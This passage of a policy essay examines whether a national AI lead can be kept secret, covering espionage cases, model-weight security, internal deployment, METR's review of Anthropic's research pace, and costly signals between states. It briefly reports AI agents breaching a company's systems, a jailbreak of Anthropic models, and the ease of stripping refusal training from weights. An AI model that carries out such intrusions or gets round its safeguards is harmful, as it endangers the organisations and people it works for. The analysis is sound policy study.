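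Outsiders still disagree about how much hardware DeepSeek had. Tom's Hardware says that DeepSeek trained R1 with 50,000 Nvidia chips, about 24 times the number in the December paper. Both figures could be right if the larger covers all the chips the company could use and the smaller only those in a single training run. An intelligence agency would conclude from the smaller figure that DeepSeek had found astonishing new methods, and from the larger that export controls had failed.

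The R1 case also shows how hard it is to protect a method once rivals know that it works. OpenAI kept the details of its method secret, but DeepSeek matched the result in just over four months. Competitors had learned from OpenAI's announcement which line of research was worth pursuing. If OpenAI had used o1 only internally, DeepSeek might have taken longer.

### Theft and spying at AI companies

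Between May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal account. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. Ding was secretly setting up an AI company in China at the time, and told investors he could build such a machine by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors first charged him in March 2024, 22 months after the copying began.

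A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that on 20 August the judge upheld the theft counts but acquitted Ding of espionage, because the evidence did not prove that Ding had deliberately worked with the Chinese government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

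The American government continued to treat the case as a matter of national security. In October it imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The trial evidence was about his plans and his pitches to investors, so the case is better evidence that an employee can take methods out of a company than that China gained much from them. Ding had about 11 months to copy files, even though he was not a skilled thief.

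On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference-room television. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. Prosecutors have not said what the engineer wanted to do with any recordings, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The company fired the engineer and said it had no sign that the person had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The engineer pleaded not guilty, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng. Someone trying to learn OpenAI's methods might find out more about its next ideas from a bug in the right meeting room than from a stolen model.

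Also in October, researchers from the security company Cathedral said their AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. eSecurity Planet reported that the agents got in through another company's software and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations with its models. It accused Cathedral of overstating the danger. Salary records and messages could still help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to recruit.

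None of these cases involved a reported loss of weights, but that is only weak evidence that none were stolen, because theft may go undetected and companies do not always report what they find. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, notes that OpenAI did not tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it believed the attacker had acted alone. A government may therefore believe a secret is safe after a rival has stolen it, as the US Navy did before it discovered John Walker's spying.

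Theft may also become easier. Lohn (2026), who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission in April that advances in AI might further improve China's ability to hack. Companies will use AI for defence too, and nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

### China hides its companies but publishes their models

Chinese AI companies are harder to infiltrate than American ones, so in that respect China would find it easier than the United States to hide a lead.

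But many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, which a spy would otherwise have to steal. The weights do not fully reveal how a company trained its model, though Chinese developers often publish papers about that too. Publishing suits a company that is behind, because it has less to lose from imitation and wants customers to adopt its products. If China took the lead, its companies would have more reason to keep their best models private, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

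Chinese plans for data centres become public as well. In 2025 Bloomberg read official investment documents and tenders and found plans for 39 sites with more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, most of them in a single county in Xinjiang. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a site of about one gigawatt that DeepSeek has not yet filled with chips. Remarks by Chinese executives also leak, as those by American executives do. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, a transcript of remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, covered the company's computing infrastructure, its training and the quality of Huawei's systems.

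How China uses its computing power is less clear. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know this without something like a requirement that computing providers identify their customers. The article expresses hope that the American government already has a good secret estimate.

China may soon become more secretive about AI. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft would restrict Chinese companies deploying certain models overseas, but would not stop foreigners from using them through a website. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licences for open-source releases. If the final rules resemble the draft, Chinese models will remain easy to study, but the government will have more say over which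 ones foreigners can download.

### What better security would cost

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND proposed five security levels for AI companies. The first would stop amateurs. The third would stop most criminal gangs and many dishonest employees, and the fifth would stop even the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. They did not think any company could reach the fifth level at the time, and expected it to take years of work and government help.

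Model weights are easier to protect than training methods because the weight file is so large. At one byte per parameter, a model with three trillion parameters takes up about three terabytes. A thief could copy it in 50 minutes over a connection that carries a gigabyte a second. If the company limited all traffic leaving the servers to a megabyte a second, the theft would take about 35 days, giving security staff much longer to notice. The limit would not protect a training method that fits on one page or in an employee's memory.

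A company can protect its methods only by restricting who knows them, and this slows research. Engineers can't fix problems in code they aren't allowed to read, and teams repeat one another's mistakes. No good public measurement of the slowdown exists. If strict security slowed a leader's research by 10%, the leader would lose 1.2 months of its lead over a year, so the restrictions would be worthwhile only if they prevented leaks that would have helped the rival more than that. For a leader six months ahead, leaking a single important method could save the rival that much time. But if only one American company accepted the delay, it would fall behind its American competitors, which is a reason for the government to impose the same rules on all of them.

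Washington has been reluctant to do this. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule on where companies could store model weights and how they had to guard them, including keeping them on separate servers from other companies' data. The legal-affairs site Lawfare says the government then lost interest. Lawfare also warns that AI companies are so short of space that they rent whatever they can get, and that landlords rarely tell them who else uses the building.

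*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, examines how the government could secure such a project. It found that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year, according to Time's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. The published version of the report leaves out how the attack works. The report also predicts that China will delay deliveries of generators, transformers and other parts if it thinks the United States is close to superintelligence. Buying these parts elsewhere, as IAPS recommends, would make American sites safer but probably slower to build.

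### Would tighter security alarm a rival?

Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals would take fortified AI sites as a sign that the leader was seeking dominance. Rivals are most likely to draw that conclusion from measures that they can see and that make sense only in a war, such as bunkers and air defences around a data centre. Background checks, locked-down laptops and limits on network traffic are almost invisible from outside, and any company with valuable secrets and criminal enemies might want them. A leader could introduce them gradually and say openly that they were meant to stop thieves.

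A rival would still notice if its spies stopped reporting. It might assume the worst, particularly if researchers stopped publishing and companies stopped releasing new models at about the same time. The risk is greatest for a leader that suddenly becomes strict after years of carelessness, because the change suggests that it has something new to protect. This favours tightening security early, while the models are less frightening. It also favours continuing to publish test results after the methods become secret, so that the rival loses access to the technology but can still see what it can do.

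### How long each secret lasts

The periods in the table are rough judgements, and the evidence for some of them is a single case.

| Secret | How long it probably lasts | What the estimate rests on |
|---|---|---|
| A new data centre of 100 MW or more | Months, and usually less time than it takes to build | Epoch AI finds such sites from permits, news and satellite images |
| A deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s | Possibly years | Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, with no known example to test it |
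| The existence of a large project inside known data centres | One or two years | The number of people who would know, and the early leak of the atomic bomb project |
| What a model on sale can do | Days or weeks | Anyone with access can test it |
| What an unreleased model can do | Months, until a release or a leak | Companies' usual release schedules |
| A training method whose results are public | Four to eight months | The interval between o1 and R1, and the average Chinese lag of seven months |
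| Model weights | Unknown | No reported loss in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases of 2026, but no way to count undetected thefts |

The estimate for methods measures how long the leader keeps its advantage rather than how long the method stays secret, since a rival may reach the same ability by another route and never learn the original method. The period could also be much longer if the leader has not shown anyone the method's results, because rivals would not know to look for it. How long weights stay secret depends a lot on how many people have them. In February 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum.

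A rival that watches an American leader from outside will therefore know more about its buildings than about its methods and unreleased models. It may overestimate a leader that is spending heavily with poor results, and underestimate one that has found a better method without building anything new. Underestimating the leader is the more dangerous mistake if AI starts to automate its own research, because the leader's AI could then improve quickly while its data centres stayed the same size.

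## Does keeping the strongest models inside companies hide national progress?

A rival has the most trouble judging models that only a company's own staff can use, and those models help determine how fast the company builds the next ones.

Internal deployment means making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that the most advanced systems would always appear inside companies first, and that some might never be released.

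### Why companies keep models to themselves

Developers keep every model in-house for some time to test it, and use by staff can reveal problems that formal tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on one task for a long time. When OpenAI let some staff use the model, it failed in ways the existing pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests and improve its monitoring.

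A company may also keep a model internal because it fears what customers would do with it, or because serving it would be too expensive. Chips used to serve customers are unavailable for research.

Of the reasons to keep a strong model inside a company, the one that matters most for a national lead is that the model can help build the next one. Stix and colleagues imagine a company going from hundreds of human researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. That could be worth far more to the company than selling access, which also helps competitors. A company that expected the first developer of AGI to win nearly everything might therefore stop selling its best models until nobody could catch up. Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up, says that superintelligence will be its only product, so outsiders may never see its earlier models.

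The largest companies still sell their new models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, lists evaluations it did before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. So far these companies have mostly delayed releases rather than withholding models entirely, though some delays have been long.

Testing the released model does not fully reveal what the company's staff had, either. Companies often train a public model to refuse dangerous requests, and may keep a research version that answers everything. A foreign tester who gets a refusal cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or the developer has blocked it.

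### How much does the delay add to the lead?

Companies rarely say when their staff started using a model. Stix and colleagues found dates for the first three cases in the table, and the fourth is more recent.

| Model | In use or finished inside the company | Available outside | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Anthropic model that an employee called as capable as ChatGPT | By May 2022 | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 | At least six months before a competitor's equivalent |
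| OpenAI's GPT-4 | Six months before release | March 2023 | Six months |
| OpenAI's Voice Engine, which imitates voices | Late 2022 | Early 2024 | More than a year |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | By 7 April 2026 | A version with more safeguards in June 2026 | At least two months |

These cases are too few and too unusual to give a reliable average, but they show that the delay can be as long as the American lead in released models, which is about six months.

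The American lead inside companies equals the lead in released models, plus the time American companies hold models back before release, minus the time Chinese companies do. If American companies wait six months and Chinese companies wait one, a public lead of six months means an internal lead of eleven. If American companies wait only two months, the internal lead is seven. Chinese companies probably release sooner, as followers tend to, but the US government cannot see their unreleased models either.

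A delay also hides more when progress speeds up. If a company's models improve twice as fast as before, a two-month delay hides as much progress as a four-month delay used to.

### Claude Mythos Preview: a known ability with few users

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. The company considered the general-purpose model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release before others had prepared (Willison, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and other organisations access so that they could test their own products (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks*, 2026).

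Outsiders learned a lot about the model's abilities from Anthropic's system card, a document that describes a model and its test results. They did not get a list of the software flaws that still needed repair, or a recipe for training such a model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) still estimated from public evidence that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

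Anthropic therefore revealed that it could find many flaws while keeping the flaws themselves secret, as Green and Long recommend. But its stated purpose was to get the flaws fixed. A government that wanted to use them against China would have kept quiet about them, and fixing software that Chinese users also run would protect those users too.

### Mathematical proofs from unreleased models

OpenAI regularly publishes what its internal models can do before anyone outside the company can use them. In July 2025, one of them solved five of the six problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best high-school students. The Decoder reported complaints that OpenAI had not disclosed the model's architecture, training data or costs. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research problems and published the attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026).

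Much stronger results followed in August 2026. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results by an internal version of Astra, the company's next major model. People used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model then wrote each argument in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Generating the text needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the prices of an existing OpenAI model, or $200 a problem. By October, people outside the company were using GPT-6 Astra.

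On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 more manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model that produced them had no confirmed release date, according to *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026). More proofs followed in November, including one that settled how quickly a computer can multiply very large matrices. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reported that in December an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology.

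A rival can check a new proof without trusting OpenAI, and the proof reveals little about the model that produced it. DeepSeek used roughly 1,100 times as many training examples to distill R1 as OpenAI posted manuscripts in October. The manuscripts contain finished arguments but omit most of the model's failed attempts, which would also help a competitor.

Rivals can still learn from the proofs that such a model is possible, as they could from OpenAI's announcement of o1 in 2024. They may learn more from how much computation the results took. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most of the October results took about as much as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a service anyone can buy. A rival could conclude that OpenAI was able to apply the same ability to thousands of other problems at once, which would be hard if each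 result needed a whole data centre for a month.

OpenAI also said that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, or roughly 11 for each family of results. A reader who saw only the successes would have overestimated the model. But OpenAI chose the problems and decided when to publish. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians advising the company called the papers "the beginning, not the completion". TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* covered objections to the secrecy around the model.

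Outsiders therefore learned what the model could do in one field and roughly what it cost to run, but not how OpenAI had trained it, when it was finished, or how good it was at anything with a military use. Mathematics is a safe subject for a display because the answers threaten nobody directly, but that also means a nervous government has to guess what the model could do in weapons research.

### METR's look inside Anthropic

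The pace of research is harder to show than a proof because the evidence is in internal records. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 people and took no payment. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training, and forecasts for a future model.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have reached only 1.2 times its old speed without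 AI. AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw early signs that this might change.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. A rival that judged Anthropic's pace by counting chips and measuring data centres would therefore have missed the acceleration.

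Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders learned the pace of progress and part of its cause, but almost nothing about the methods.

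Readers must rely on METR's judgement for the central figure. METR had some reason to be lenient, since by its own admission it could lose access to companies later if it criticised redactions, but it published an unflattering account anyway. It also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how the company divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Outsiders would have learned something about the company's priorities from that check.

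Looking only at released models makes the acceleration seem smaller. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the old pace. That difference is well within METR's uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz thinks including internal models matters more for interpreting the trend than for the estimate itself, because someone who saw only public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued as before.

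METR also compared the public and private versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2, considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, and added that a true figure above 2 was plausible. One indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was accurate, but it left readers with a lower estimate than the company's staff had.

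This matters because a factor of two was close to Anthropic's early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed that threshold.

### What does the government know?

A company can withhold a model from customers and still tell its government about it. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that current rules require little disclosure about internal use, and that most duties begin when a company releases a system to outsiders. Earlier, Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed laws and found that most definitions of "deploy" could be read to include internal use. A regulator might therefore have the authority to ask about an unreleased model that the company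 has no duty to report.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is the clearest exception. The largest frontier developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. However, a company could describe a model's dangers without revealing its lead over competitors, and the summaries go to a state emergency agency that has no role in dealing with China.

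The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks companies to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, but the main report to the EU's AI Office is due around the time the model goes on the European market. The underlying law, the AI Act, generally exempts models that a company uses only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. A company might claim this exemption for a model that only does research, but a regulator could reply that the research is essential to the next product.

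The US government examines companies' models mainly through voluntary testing. Under agreements signed in August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic give the body now called CAISI access to major new models before and after their public release. This can give the government an early look at a coming product, but the agreements would apply less clearly to a model that a company never planned to release.

The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, and minimum standards for their controls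 are due by the end of January 2027. Those standards will help determine how closely the auditors examine models in internal use. Even if the audits are thorough, company directors might learn more from them than the White House does.

Officials have had to ask for information after things went wrong. In August 2026, dozens of members of Congress demanded details of security lapses at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies answered, but Rep. Greg Casar's office said that neither had provided enough (*Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). In October, the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed both companies about safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report and whatever else the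 company knows about the pace of its research.

These demands suggest that parts of the American government know less about internal models than METR does. METR's first Frontier Risk Report drew on tests of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR needed the companies' approval to disclose non-public evidence, but they could not edit its conclusions. Intelligence agencies may know more than Congress does, but outsiders cannot check this.

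### What do investors learn?

Companies that sell shares to the public have to tell investors about their business, and anyone in Beijing can read the filings. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions the month before. On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had reached its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had seen from current ones.

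A rival has some reason to believe such statements, because investors can sue a company that misleads them. That makes a false claim in a filing riskier than a chief executive's boast in an interview. But a company about to sell shares also benefits from appearing to pull ahead, and a filing can be truthful while choosing the most impressive measures. The share of code written by AI, for instance, is weak evidence of who had the ideas.

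Filings reveal less about private companies. Safe Superintelligence has no product to test and no public accounts, so its position is much harder to judge than Anthropic's.

### Does withholding mislead rivals or warn them?

Withheld models could make China underestimate the American lead, because most comparisons rank only models that outsiders can use. In October, the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported a 3% gap based on a public leaderboard. That same month, OpenAI posted hundreds of proofs by a model that was not on sale. A Chinese official who relied on the leaderboard would have thought the two countries were nearly level.

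But a rival that knows companies hold models back can account for the delay, and may overestimate it. Suppose the public lead is six months, Chinese companies release their models immediately, and Chinese analysts think the American delay is between two and 12 months. The true lead could then be from eight to 18 months, and a cautious government would prepare for 18. If the real delay was two months, American secrecy would have made China overestimate the lead by ten months.

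The second mistake seems more likely among people who follow AI professionally. OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly announced that they have stronger models than the ones they sell, so their silence about the details doesn't suggest that they have none. Press coverage can make the hidden progress seem larger. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, but its opening sentence omitted METR's qualification that this applied to well-specified tasks.

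There is little direct public evidence of how Chinese leaders interpret withheld models. Chinese military researchers' response to AlphaGo suggests that they might see OpenAI's proofs, too, as a sign of American state power. But if Chinese policymakers care more about using AI throughout the economy than about reaching AGI, as Chan told Congress, they may pay more attention to products than to demonstrations. A Chinese intelligence service that had penetrated an American company would not need to infer anything from the public record, and would have strong reason to hide what it knew.

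Withholding models therefore hides the size of a lead much better than its existence. It also makes surprises more likely. If a company releases a model it has used internally for six months, a rival watching only public products will see half a year of progress at once. The rival might mistake this for a sudden breakthrough, the kind of event most likely to make it fear that time is running out.

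### Company secrets and state secrets

Commercial secrecy explains all three cases. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview because of what hackers might do with it, and redacted METR's report to avoid helping other developers. OpenAI advertised its model's results but did not release the model. Some of the developers Anthropic wanted to avoid helping are Chinese, so the redaction also protects the national lead, but that does not make it government policy.

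In the American government's most forceful public intervention, the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, days after their release, and the company shut off access to both. Masnick (2026) reports that the trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and that Amazon had alerted the government. Officials cited national security, according to Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's new AI model* (2026). The order kept foreigners from using the models, but their existence and rough capabilities were already public knowledge.

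None of these episodes shows a government ordering a company to conceal how advanced its AI is. In the autumn of 2026, American officials were mostly trying to get information out of companies. These episodes are only moderate evidence that no such order exists, because the government would classify one. SB 53 also lets companies redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or national security. They have to explain in general terms what they removed and why, but readers cannot check whether the stated reason is the real one.

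Whether a company or the government hides a model matters less to a rival than to Americans, since the rival finds the model equally hard to assess either way. It matters a great deal, though, if Washington wants to show the rival evidence of American progress. A president trying to calm Beijing by proving that this progress was slower than Beijing feared would need the internal records that Anthropic removed from METR's report, along with its competitors' records. Anthropic would have its own reasons to refuse, and its competitors would have the same reasons.

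## Can a leader reassure its rivals by showing what it has?

If the president obtained those records and showed them to Beijing, Chinese officials would learn how fast American AI was improving. They might relax if they had feared something worse, but they would still not know what the United States meant to do with its lead. Openness can therefore do more to reassure a rival that mainly fears the leader's pace than one that mainly fears its intentions.

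### The case for a visible race

In her chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, Sarah Kreps worries mainly that states will be unsure of each other's capabilities. She starts from the security dilemma: when a state arms to defend itself, other states often cannot tell whether it is preparing to attack, so they assume the worst and arm too. She blames this uncertainty for the Soviet-American crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. She expects AI to make the problem worse, because a state can count a rival's missiles but cannot easily inspect the rival's private code and data.

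Kreps proposes moderate openness. Governments and competing companies would see test results and roughly how much computing power each developer used, but developers could keep their designs and training data secret. Hardware audits and records of energy use would help confirm the figures. She also hopes that AGI would reduce misunderstandings, for example by simulating how a rival would react to a blockade.

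She admits that a state may end up worse off if it alone discloses its progress. China, for instance, might decide that secrecy would give it an advantage in a crisis, and an open United States would have revealed its position without getting anything in return. She therefore suggests opening up in gradual steps that each side can verify.

Miles Brundage, in the same collection, objects to the speed that Kreps recommends. He points out that outside testers often get only days or weeks with a new model, whereas companies used to hold some models back for many months. A race can be open without being fast, so his objection does not count against openness.

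A bigger problem is that the indicators Kreps lists may miss important progress. For example, a rival watching computing power would not have seen the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Kreps also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If AGI is much closer, governments have less time to agree on better indicators.

### Why showing strength does not prove restraint

Patell and Guest focus on the other doubt. They ask how the United States could convince a rival that it would not threaten the rival's survival even if AI made it easy to do so, and they identify two problems.

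The first, the power-shift problem, is that a government's behaviour today is poor evidence of what it would do once nobody could punish it. The United States may respect another country's sovereignty now because violating it would have serious consequences. With a decisive strategic advantage, it might face almost none.

The type-shift problem is that the government may change. Voters may elect a more aggressive president, or the same officials may become more ambitious as they get closer to dominance. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the leader became aggressive, but only 20 if it launched a preventive attack that was certain to work. The rival would then tolerate at most a 20% chance that a restrained leader becomes aggressive. If each new administration had a 12% chance of being aggressive, the rival could accept one change of president. Over two changes, the chance of at least one aggressive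 administration would be about 23%, so the rival would attack.

### Which promises would a rival believe?

A leader could try to prove its intentions with a costly signal. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds, according to when the leader incurs the cost and whether its later behaviour affects the size of that cost.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Example | Does it discourage the leader from using its advantage? |
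|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Giving away valuable research | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | No |
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public pledge | Yes, if the penalty is larger than the gain |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | A deposit held by another country | Yes, if the deposit is larger than the gain |

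An example shows why sunk costs fail to reassure a rival. Suppose a war would cost the leader 50, and dominance would be worth 200 to an aggressive government but nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would pay up to 50 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would pay up to 250, because it would also expect to gain the 200 later. An aggressive government would therefore pay any price that a restrained one would, so the rival learns nothing about the leader's intentions from the payment.

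Openness has a serious weakness as a signal, because an aggressive leader might also publish its methods to buy time, even though doing so gives up something valuable and cannot be undone. Publication could also reassure the rival by helping it catch up, but the leader would then lose its lead.

A refundable deposit can work because the leader loses it only by breaking its promise. The aggressive government in the example would still gain 50 by using its advantage if the deposit were 150, but it would lose 50 if the deposit were 250, so it would hold back. A restrained government would get its money back with either deposit. With the larger deposit, the rival would be safe from both kinds of government, even if it never found out which one it faced.

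A damaged reputation alone is probably too small a penalty to make a leading state keep its promises. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Foreign governments usually punish a state by refusing to deal with it later, which would matter little to a state that dominated them all.

Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips as a deposit. The United States would keep many of its chips in a country it had little control over, and use them over the internet. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy them. The chips could stay there indefinitely, so an aggressive government could not simply wait to get them back, as it could with money due to be returned on a fixed date. But chips become obsolete, so the United States would have to keep sending new ones to maintain the deposit's value.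 It might also become so rich through AI that it could afford to lose the chips. Or it might recover them by force, though it would have to strike the host and the rival at about the same time, before the host could destroy them.

Patell and Guest regard such a deposit as speculative and far outside normal national security policy. The companies that own the chips also seem unlikely to agree to it without compensation.

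### Guarantees that rule out some uses

A leader could go further and make certain attacks impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, American developers might build models that refuse to help design weapons for disarming another country, even if the American government asks.

Developers cannot yet train models to refuse dangerous requests reliably. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove this training at little expense, so a rival that tested one copy would not know how another would behave. Even a model that refused every dangerous request might make a scientific discovery that the military could use, or help build a successor without the same limits.

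Weapons might be easier to limit than models. An "active shield" would be a weapon that could fire only after an enemy attack. Its computer would have to recognise an attack, and both its owner and the enemy would have reasons to deceive it. A missile that switched itself off over a particular country would be simpler, because it would only have to detect its location. The rival would still have to check that the leader had not altered the missile or built others without the restriction. Nuclear powers already put electronic locks on some warheads to prevent unauthorised use, but these locks do not restrain the government itself.

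The United States could take smaller steps sooner. It could appoint officials known for restraint, have developers write respect for national sovereignty into the published rules for their models, and require the president to consult Congress before a first strike. Presidents now sometimes order limited attacks without asking Congress and report them within 48 hours. Consultation would let members object in advance, making it harder for one person to break the promise.

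Some of these steps would also disclose information. If the Pentagon announced stricter oversight of AI-designed weapons in its most secret programmes, China might conclude that such weapons were on the way. Patell and Guest think the benefits would probably outweigh this risk, because the announcement would be only weak evidence that the United States was close to a decisive advantage.

### Reassurance is easier while rivals are unsure

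None of these measures would fully reassure a rival that was certain the leader would gain a decisive advantage and use it. But the leader may not need to reassure it fully. In the type-shift example, the rival attacks if it puts the danger above 20%. The leader therefore has to cut the rival's estimate by four fifths if the rival starts out certain, but by only one fifth if it starts at 25%.

A rival might also expect to catch up eventually. The leader's restraint would then have to last only until the rival caught up, so a deposit that held the leader back for five years could work as well as a permanent one.

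Kreps wants to remove doubts about capability, but Patell and Guest find reassurance easier while those doubts remain. Evidence of the leader's progress will help reassure its rival if the leader is further from a decisive advantage than the rival fears, but will make the leader's promises harder to believe if it is closer. A leader that expects to pull far ahead would therefore do better to make its commitments early, while its rival still thinks it may never need them.

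### When inspection helps an attacker

A rival may want to check the leader's claims, but inspection can put the leader in danger. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an arms agreement needs enough openness to show that each side is complying, but not so much that it threatens either side's security. Often no level of openness meets both conditions. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where inspections that could have shown Iraq had disarmed could also have helped the United States attack it.

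Suppose a state would gain 40 by cheating on an arms agreement undetected and lose 20 if inspectors caught it. It will comply only if the inspectors have at least a two-thirds chance of catching it. For simplicity, suppose this chance equals the share of the state's activities that they can see. The state gains 10 from the agreement because it ends an arms race. But letting inspectors see everything would reduce the state's security by 30, and partial access would reduce it proportionately less. The state will therefore let them see at most a third of its activities, which is too little for the agreement to work. If full access reduced its security by only 12, it would let them see up to 83%, and an agreement would be possible.

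In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls on the wrong side of this line, in what they call a "dead zone" for arms control. One reason is that its civilian and military uses look alike, since software that plans deliveries can also coordinate military drones. The other is that AI is becoming part of so many industries and weapons that inspectors looking for violations would also see much else. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, visit specialised sites and learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject the idea of an AI agency modelled on the UN's nuclear inspectors.

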